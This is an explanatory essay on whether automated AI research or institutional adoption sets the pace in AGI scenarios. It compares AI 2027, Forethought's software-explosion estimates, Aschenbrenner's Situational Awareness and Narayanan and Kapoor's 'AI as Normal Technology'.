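# Intelligence explosion or institutional diffusion: what sets the pace in AGI scenarios

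## What sets the pace in an AGI scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Nobody knows when or whether such AI will arrive, so much of the writing about it consists of scenarios, which are stories about how it might come about and what might happen next. In many of these scenarios, a company finds that its AI can do AI research.

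In one scenario, an AI company uses thousands of copies of its AI to develop a successor, without needing agreement from anyone outside the company. The copies propose training methods, run experiments on the company's own chips and keep what works. Some weeks later, they have produced a better AI, which takes over the work.

In another scenario, an office in a defence ministry hears about the AI and decides it wants it. Staff write a requirement, find the money and arrange a contract. Security staff then examine the system before it may run on a government network (in the United States, the formal approval is called an "authority to operate"), and its intended users take a training course. By the time they log in, the company has released several newer models.

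Both accounts could be true of the same company in the same year, but they differ in their driver, the process whose speed determines when the other events happen. Forecasters who work on AI safety often treat the development of the next AI as the driver, while defence and security analysts often treat it as the process of getting contracts, approvals and training courses in place.

One way to find what sets the pace is to vary the speed of one process and see which dates change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory produces a better model every two months, and that an army needs 24 months to get any one model from contract to soldiers. The army's model is then 12 generations old when it enters service. If research doubles in speed, the model will be 24 generations old but will arrive on the same day. If the army halves its 24 months, the model will arrive a year sooner. The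 army's procedures therefore set the date when soldiers use the model, but they don't affect when the laboratory has a model that can break into a foreign network, which depends on research. So an author's answer depends partly on which events they think matter.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The scenario method is a product of defence planning. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, traces it to Herman Kahn, a strategist who refined it after the Second World War at RAND, the American research organisation. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation, and insisted that it was not a predictive device. Writing out the steps forces an analyst to deal with details that are skipped in an abstract discussion, and shows where someone's choice would change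 the course of events. Kahn also admitted that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they don't focus on. A reader can therefore finish a vivid AGI scenario set in a laboratory without thinking about a contracting office.

A scenario only describes what could happen, while a forecast puts a probability on an outcome, usually with a date, such as a 50% chance of AGI before 2035. A forecaster who makes enough of these builds a track record. *Scenarios Overview*, a short guide to the scenario method, recommends writing two to four scenarios as a set, so that readers don't mistake any one of them for the official future.

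AI scenarios blur this line, sometimes by design. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell one story, with dates, in which automated AI research leads to superhuman AI. They call it a scenario forecast and say they aim for predictive accuracy, while granting that it depicts one of many possible futures. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more valuable as hypotheses even when each is unlikely. A story with six steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has about a one in four chance of happening as written.

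The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later, because AGI could arrive decades after that year but could not arrive before the forecast was made. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025, and of 2030, 2035 and 2033 by that November. The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher, a somewhat different milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

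The best-known statement of the opposite view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month. Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the median outcome, and they mix prediction with advice to governments, so the essay isn't a scenario in Kahn's sense. Comparing it with *AI 2027* therefore means comparing one pair's middle case with another group's most likely year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In that story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040, so the date depends on their decisions rather than on research or procurement.

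### From invention to diffusion

Arguments about pace get muddled when people use "AI can do this" to mean different things. Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages, adapted from the study of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it can require new organisational structures, norms and laws.

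Legal work illustrates the difference between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A Jotwell review describes a new version of a language model as an invention and a better legal research tool that runs on the model as an innovation. A firm that buys the tool has adopted it. Diffusion is the long process in which most firms buy the tool and change how they train and bill for junior lawyers, and courts settle what a lawyer must check before filing.

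A capability can exist at the start of this sequence and be missing at the end. Epic, an American health-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace part of the failure to one of the tool's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A prescription is an excellent clue in old records, but on a ward it comes too late because the doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects the infection.

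Even a product that works and is free can be available long before people use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are now old, but the distinction between availability and use still holds. It applies more strongly to an army, where soldiers usually can't decide for themselves to start using a new system.

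The early stages often cannot advance without what people learn in the later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two systems that improve through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took some 20 years to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes hurt people and engineers have to finish each round of trials before they can safely begin a wider one.

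Much of the dispute about pace is over which of these AI research resembles. A good deal of it resembles chess, because code runs or fails, a training method raises a score or doesn't, and researchers can see the result without leaving the laboratory. If that is enough to reach AGI, the company in the opening story can repeat this cycle many times before the defence ministry has signed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't enough. In the Asterisk essay they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors, they hold that AGI in a strong sense will not come out of a laboratory, and that building it will take a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the speed. On that view, diffusion slows the development of AGI as well as its effects.

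### Where the two ways of thinking came from

The idea that AI could set its own pace goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His guess that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up well, but he also thought, in a passage collected on organism.earth, that one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth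 century.

Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving but doesn't establish how fast. If the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits inside 24 months. If each later one instead takes a tenth longer than the last, because the easy ideas have gone, ten redesigns take about 16 years and there is no explosion. The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated Good's passage as a question about the growth rate that results from putting cognitive gains back into further cognitive work. Present-day versions of the argument also start from a lower threshold than Good's. Lifland and colleagues set theirs at a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if the AI doesn't surpass people at everything. Smith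 (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, complains that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco still centres on the old idea of an intelligence explosion.

The other way of thinking comes from the history of general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy but bring their benefits only after much else has changed. The standard example is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors and generators were common but their effect on productivity was hard to find. Factory owners gained little by electrifying their existing plants. The gains came when they redesigned the building around the production line and changed workers' tasks, hiring and training to match. Political scientists have asked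 a similar question about armed forces. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains who adopts a new way of fighting by how much money and reorganisation it requires, and by each armed force's ability to manage both, which is its adoption capacity. Findings from one literature can't simply be applied to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own.

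The two traditions mostly answer different questions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and the world will then change very fast. Good's argument supports the first two claims, while David's work on factories bears on the third. One can consistently expect an explosion in the laboratory and decades of slow reorganisation outside it, though a believer in the explosion will ask why superhuman AI could not speed up the reorganisation too.

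### Communities and positions

Many people in AI safety expect an intelligence explosion to set the pace, and many in security expect procurement to, but some of the most widely read work in each field is an exception.

The later parts of *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, are almost entirely about national security, and the whole case rests on an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner argues that if the explosion is rapid, a lead of mere months could decide the military balance, perhaps before anyone has broadly deployed the new systems, because superhuman hacking alone might shut down an opponent's forces. The essay's main historical analogy, the Gulf War of 1991, fits this argument poorly. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign, but its forces had already bought, issued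 and trained with the equipment that gave them that lead. The analogy shows what superior weapons do once an army has them, but it doesn't show how long an army takes to get them.

Security institutions now study the intelligence explosion. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations in which policymakers and others face global disruption from advanced AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports on a workshop about the automation of AI research. Larsen of *AI 2027* is among the people listed on its cover. The best-known academic case for slow diffusion comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rather than from a ministry or war college.

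In the Asterisk essay, both sides of the debate agree that AI behaves like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They agree that when AI automates one part of the research process, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed it within the decade. The remaining disagreement, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls "paradigmatic", is whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that ends with systems able to get past the obstacles on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely.

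## The case that automated AI research sets the pace

People who expect an intelligence explosion to set the pace point out that an AI company is the first user of its own AI. The company already has the chips, code, data and earlier results its research requires, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt the AI.

The AI doesn't have to be good at much besides AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner grants that robotics may prove hard and that biology needs physical laboratories. But AI researchers work entirely on computers, where they read the literature, think of a question, run an experiment, interpret the result and start again. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain withholds a model named Agent-2 from the public, officially because it is dangerous but really because the company wants to concentrate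 on its own research.

The company needed outsiders earlier to finance and make the chips and to supply the electricity. Many analysts therefore treat the stock of chips as fixed and ask how much progress the company could make through better software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in terms of labour, with each better AI enlarging the effective research workforce.

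### From writing code to choosing experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation covers writing the code, running it and monitoring it for problems, while selection includes coming up with ideas, deciding which ones deserve scarce chips and interpreting the results. They expect AI to master implementation first, because code is easier to check than a research idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that everything needed to automate the engineering side of building today's systems already existed, and that later models might supply the creative ideas as well.

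Fast coding alone doesn't produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half thinking and waiting for results. If an AI writes the code 100 times faster, the week's work still takes just over half a week, so the researcher works only about twice as fast. In a more detailed version of this calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold but progress in algorithms only about fivefold. Much of that gain comes from wasting fewer chips. The AI can look for bugs before an experiment starts and stop a failed one at any hour. A company can also give all its chips to its best project for a while, because the code for the next experiment is ready when the last one finishes.

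Once writing code takes almost no time or effort, the choice of experiments matters more. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two hypothetical versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. Their median estimate was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast, with a 3.25-fold difference from the choice of experiments alone. Eight friends' guesses about hypothetical companies are weak evidence, but the later stages of the forecast rely on them because those stages consist largely of AI choosing experiments better than any human could.

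When AI does all of this work, better software also adds research labor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level, thanks to better algorithms or data. Better software can also reduce the computing needed to run a model. A company that learns to run its AI researcher on half as many chips can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. If it makes each copy more capable instead, an analyst can measure the gain as the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful.

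In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected many millions within a few years. Those copies might do little work at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Further efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed.

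### Why the loop might speed up or fizzle out

A growing AI workforce speeds up progress only if it grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month on a fixed set of chips. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Were that pattern to continue, every later doubling would happen within eight months of the start. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

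Economists have a standard equation for this contest:

g = A · L^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of software, g is its growth rate, L is research labour, and A is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. λ is below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% when L stays the same.

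While humans do the research, the ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, and a company must keep adding people to sustain steady software growth. Under full automation it no longer has to hire, because L grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for L makes g proportional to S^(λ−β), so as software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β (r > 1) and slows down if it is smaller (r < 1).

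Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes 6 months and that β is 0.5. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 84% | 1.3 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
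| 0.8 | 0.4 | 107% | 11.2 months | 84 months |

The cases look much alike at first. Two doublings take about 11 months at r = 1.5 and a little over 12 at r = 0.8, so after a year an outside observer could hardly tell which path the company was on. By the tenth doubling the difference is enormous. If r stayed at 1.5 forever, the equation would give infinitely good software by month 38, so the equation must fail before then. No software will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top expert, and as software approaches whatever the physical limit is, r has to fall towards zero.

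An r of exactly 1 would be an odd coincidence if technology alone determined r. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress near a steady rate anyway, in which case human decisions would set the pace. People would slow progress when it seemed alarming and let it speed up when it seemed slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

Progress could also be fast without an explosion. If the first software doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would still improve around 30-fold in a bit under a year.

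### What the record suggests about r

Because r links research effort to software improvement, researchers can estimate it from the years in which humans did the work. They divide the growth rate of a type of software's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In a rough example from Eth and Davidson, the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems while the workforce grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. Eth and Davidson warn readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

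The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle). Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that these figures miss, such as new capabilities. They lower that to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, because the historical gains came while researchers had more and more chips for experiments.

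Davidson's follow-up for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from the 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4. The estimate then falls to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up. The last step, to 1.2, assumes that returns get worse as software matures.

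The median ends up close to where it started only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the initial doubling, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, r would fall below 1 even before the last step. The range is more informative than the median. It implies a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation, which is high enough to take an intelligence explosion seriously but too low to assume one will happen.

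The equation itself may also be wrong. It has some support, since models of this kind explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied. But Eth and Davidson concede that some other relationship might fit AI better, which could overturn their analysis.

### How much progress might fit into a year

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but predicting a date also requires a starting speed and a stopping point. Forethought's follow-up begins its simulations when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, which multiplies research labour by 900. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered the same situation and thought that computing for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Five of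 them guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If half of normal progress comes from software and half from additional chips, a fivefold overall speed-up means a tenfold speed-up in software. After considering other methods as well, the follow-up uses a range of 2 to 32 for the software speed-up, with a median of 8.

One of those other methods is to imagine the opposite change. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three invented companies:

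| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading AI companies | World's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company has about the same total of chips multiplied by time, so the companies differ only in labour. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would match all of SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. If moving from slow to normal labour gains that much, it seems strange that moving from normal to automated labour should gain almost nothing. This may not be so strange, though, because a real company chooses how many people to hire for its chips and has no reason to hire far beyond the point where more people stop being useful.

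The follow-up estimates that the limits of software lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researcher. It assumes that training this AI takes 10^28 computing operations. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 while learning over a lifetime, which leaves about four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. The rest is a guess about how far human learning falls short of the best possible, which Forethought calls a massive remaining uncertainty. Human learning falls short because brains see little data, much of it irrelevant to the job, and evolution had to fit them into a skull.

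With these inputs, the simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years of progress roughly separates GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require either implausibly large efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift.

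Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump in speed rather than from later acceleration. If software progresses eight times faster for a year, without accelerating further, the resulting eight years of software progress count in the model as four years of overall progress, which already passes the three-year mark. With the model's median values, each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before. A reader who doubts that r exceeds 1 can therefore still expect a very fast year or so, but ten years of progress in one would require r to stay favourable for a long time and software to be far from its limits.

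The simulations also leave out the people who might slow progress by stopping to understand what the AI has discovered, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. Long training runs could cause delays too, but a company that becomes 30 times more efficient can use a factor of 3 to shorten its runs and the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. A version of the simulation that includes this trade-off reaches much the same result. The simulations also add no new chips, whereas a real company would almost certainly keep buying them, which would speed up progress.

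### The stages in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely less on r than on a series of milestones. For each milestone, they estimate how long humans would need to reach the next one without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 5, a company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in five weeks without AI. The dates below assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. The ranges are 80% intervals.

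| Stage | Multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next stage | Projected date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the whole of an AI researcher's job | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
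| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | None | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The work between the first two stages would take humans about four years, but in this forecast it takes about four months because the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way. The next 19 years of work also take about four months, and the last 95 years of work take about two months. Diminishing returns are severe, with each stage requiring far more work than the last, but the AI's speed rises even faster.

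Kokotajlo and Lifland tried several ways of estimating the multiplier, which they put at 25. Multiplying together the ways a superhuman researcher could save time gave 417, which felt too high to them, so they relied on two methods that draw on surveys. One starts from an informal poll about how much slower research would go with a tenth of the chips. A researcher who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth of the chips for each hour of thought, and they estimate that this cuts a thirtyfold gain to about sevenfold. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the gain by 3, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then reduce the result because copies of one AI share its blind spots, which leaves 26. The other survey method gives 24. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5 for quality, and Kokotajlo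 and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

Kokotajlo and colleagues turn these numbers into a story about one company, OpenBrain. In June 2027, it uses 6% of its computing to run 250,000 copies of its AI and 25% for experiments. Removing all the human researchers would only halve its speed. Its algorithms improve ten times faster than they would without AI, but overall progress is only five times faster because the supply of chips grows at its normal rate. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a newer model, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human. They make about a year of algorithmic progress every week and will soon reach the limits of their own design. Even a very high speed multiplier can't produce more progress than the remaining ideas allow.

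The army in the earlier example takes 24 months to get a model from contract to soldiers. If it signed a contract when the superhuman coder appeared in March 2027, its soldiers would have the model in March 2029, almost a year after the supplement's median date for superintelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that the world would have to deal with the consequences of an intelligence explosion far faster than human institutions are designed to.

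The projected dates, however, are much less certain than the story. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes cases in which the loop doesn't produce superintelligence for generations. By a rough calculation, Forethought's follow-up gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then moved the projected date for full automation of coding about three to five years later, partly because it projected less help from AI before that point. The group's 2026 forecasts have moved earlier again.

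### Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner wrote a year before *AI 2027* and relied more on the number of researchers AI could supply. He assumes that the AI industry will have tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027 and that a person thinks at about 100 tokens, or fragments of words, per minute. The chips could then run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory, and soon afterwards each could work at many times human speed. Aschenbrenner expects them to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would be at least a 100,000-fold gain. He compares that to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from an AI that is already as good as an expert.

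Aschenbrenner's estimate assumes that each added researcher contributes little. A workforce a million times larger produces progress only ten times faster, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 in the growth law, compared with 0.3 in the central case of Forethought's follow-up. At 0.17, multiplying labour by 900 would speed up software progress only about threefold, so Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration depends on having an enormous number of researchers.

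Aschenbrenner takes several objections seriously. The last tenth of a researcher's work may be especially hard to automate, which would keep humans as the bottleneck. He thinks this would cause a delay of a couple of years, with the tenfold acceleration arriving by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. Ideas may also get harder to find, but he argues that a million-fold increase in research effort is far more than was needed to sustain past progress. He considers the shortage of computing for experiments the most important bottleneck, but thinks better-designed experiments could produce ten times as much progress with the same chips.

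Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised the counterargument that Aschenbrenner finds perhaps the most compelling. Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to the leading laboratories, if more research effort speeds up progress so dramatically. If they contribute little because they can't see a laboratory's code or know what it has already tried, automated researchers inside the company wouldn't have that problem. But if the reason is that academics lack the chips to test their ideas at scale, a hundred million AI researchers sharing one company's chips could face much the same constraint.

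## The case that adoption by institutions sets the pace

A hundred million automated researchers would change little outside their own company until somebody used their discoveries. People who expect adoption to set the pace think this is the slow step. In their view, a technology shifts the balance of power only after armies, ministries and firms have reorganized around it, which takes years however good the technology is.

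Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this was no reason to adopt their view, just as a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it.

### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor see different obstacles at each stage between a new method and its effects on society, so clearing one doesn't clear the next. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan set them out roughly as follows, with diffusion split into early use and later adaptation:

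| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Turning a model into a product; reliability lags behind capability | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves; safety | Surveys |
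| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Benchmark scores, which AI companies publish with each new model, measure only the first row. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people who took the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can infer very little from this about whether it could practise law. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, are also the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

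An AI agent can also score well on a benchmark and still be unreliable. Suppose an agent processes 70% of an insurer's claims correctly. If it always fails on the same kinds of claim, the insurer can let it handle the other kinds unchecked, but if it might fail on any claim, someone has to check them all. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reported that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished these two cases. The team built measures of reliability, such as whether an agent behaves consistently, still works after small changes in its environment and detects its own failures. Among models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

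That trend is slow, but it doesn't limit how dependable AI work can be. Organisations already get dependable work from undependable people by having someone else check it. An insurer could use a second AI to check the first, although copies of the same model would be poor checkers because they would tend to miss the same errors.

When an AI's mistakes hurt people, developers can't easily close the gap by letting it practise on the public. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues catalogued about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most ran on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Much of what an AI would need to know at work is also unwritten, and it may have to learn this separately in each organisation because privacy rules and caution stop one hospital from sharing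 its records with another's supplier.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes paying enough people to let an AI company record them at work, then training the next model on the recordings. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Recordings would probably work well for insurance claims. They would help less with events such as invasions, which are too rare to provide many recordings.

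People can be slow to adopt a product even after it works. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after it gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. Slow adoption was therefore a real obstacle, but OpenAI removed much of it with one product change that didn't require users to learn anything.

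### Why self-improving AI might still have to wait

An AI that improves its own design gets better at the tasks its design was limiting. But Narayanan and Kapoor think most limits on AI's effects lie elsewhere, in the time it takes to run experiments on people, change laws and win trust. Their usual example is medicine. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Even if an AI designed an excellent drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need time to find out how the drug affected patients.

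But people can shorten these waits when they want to. In 2020, regulators authorised COVID vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Institutions still set the pace, but they chose a much faster one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that finding a bottleneck should only be the start of the analysis, and ask whether computer simulation and better-designed regulators could speed up drug testing.

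Software engineering offers a test outside medicine. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if it took no time, a team could finish only one and a half times as many projects. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same pattern in other fields, where AI may take over every task that people can specify, but people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to specify.

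Narayanan therefore treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. Existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, as organisations work through the obstacles one by one. If so, the first country to make a laboratory breakthrough would not automatically gain the economic rewards.

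This reasoning is weakest where the remaining work is slow only because people do it. No physical limit makes planning or testing software slow, so an AI that learned to do both would remove the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument also fits products better than weapons. A drug company depends on a regulator, doctors and patients, but an intelligence agency can use an AI to break into a foreign network without outside cooperation.

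### How great powers rise

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the influence of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies why some countries gain more than others from the same technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the biggest gains go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most industries. Those gains arrive decades after the invention and often go to a country other than the one that invented the technology. The usual account holds instead that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits before others catch up.

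Before the First World War, German firms dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, then the most science-based industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which American manufacturers used to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Although the United States didn't have the best scientists, it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and agreed on common standards, so methods could spread from one industry to another. Electricity came too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain, since most of its effect on productivity came after 1914. Ding finds a similar pattern in the late twentieth century, when Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy.

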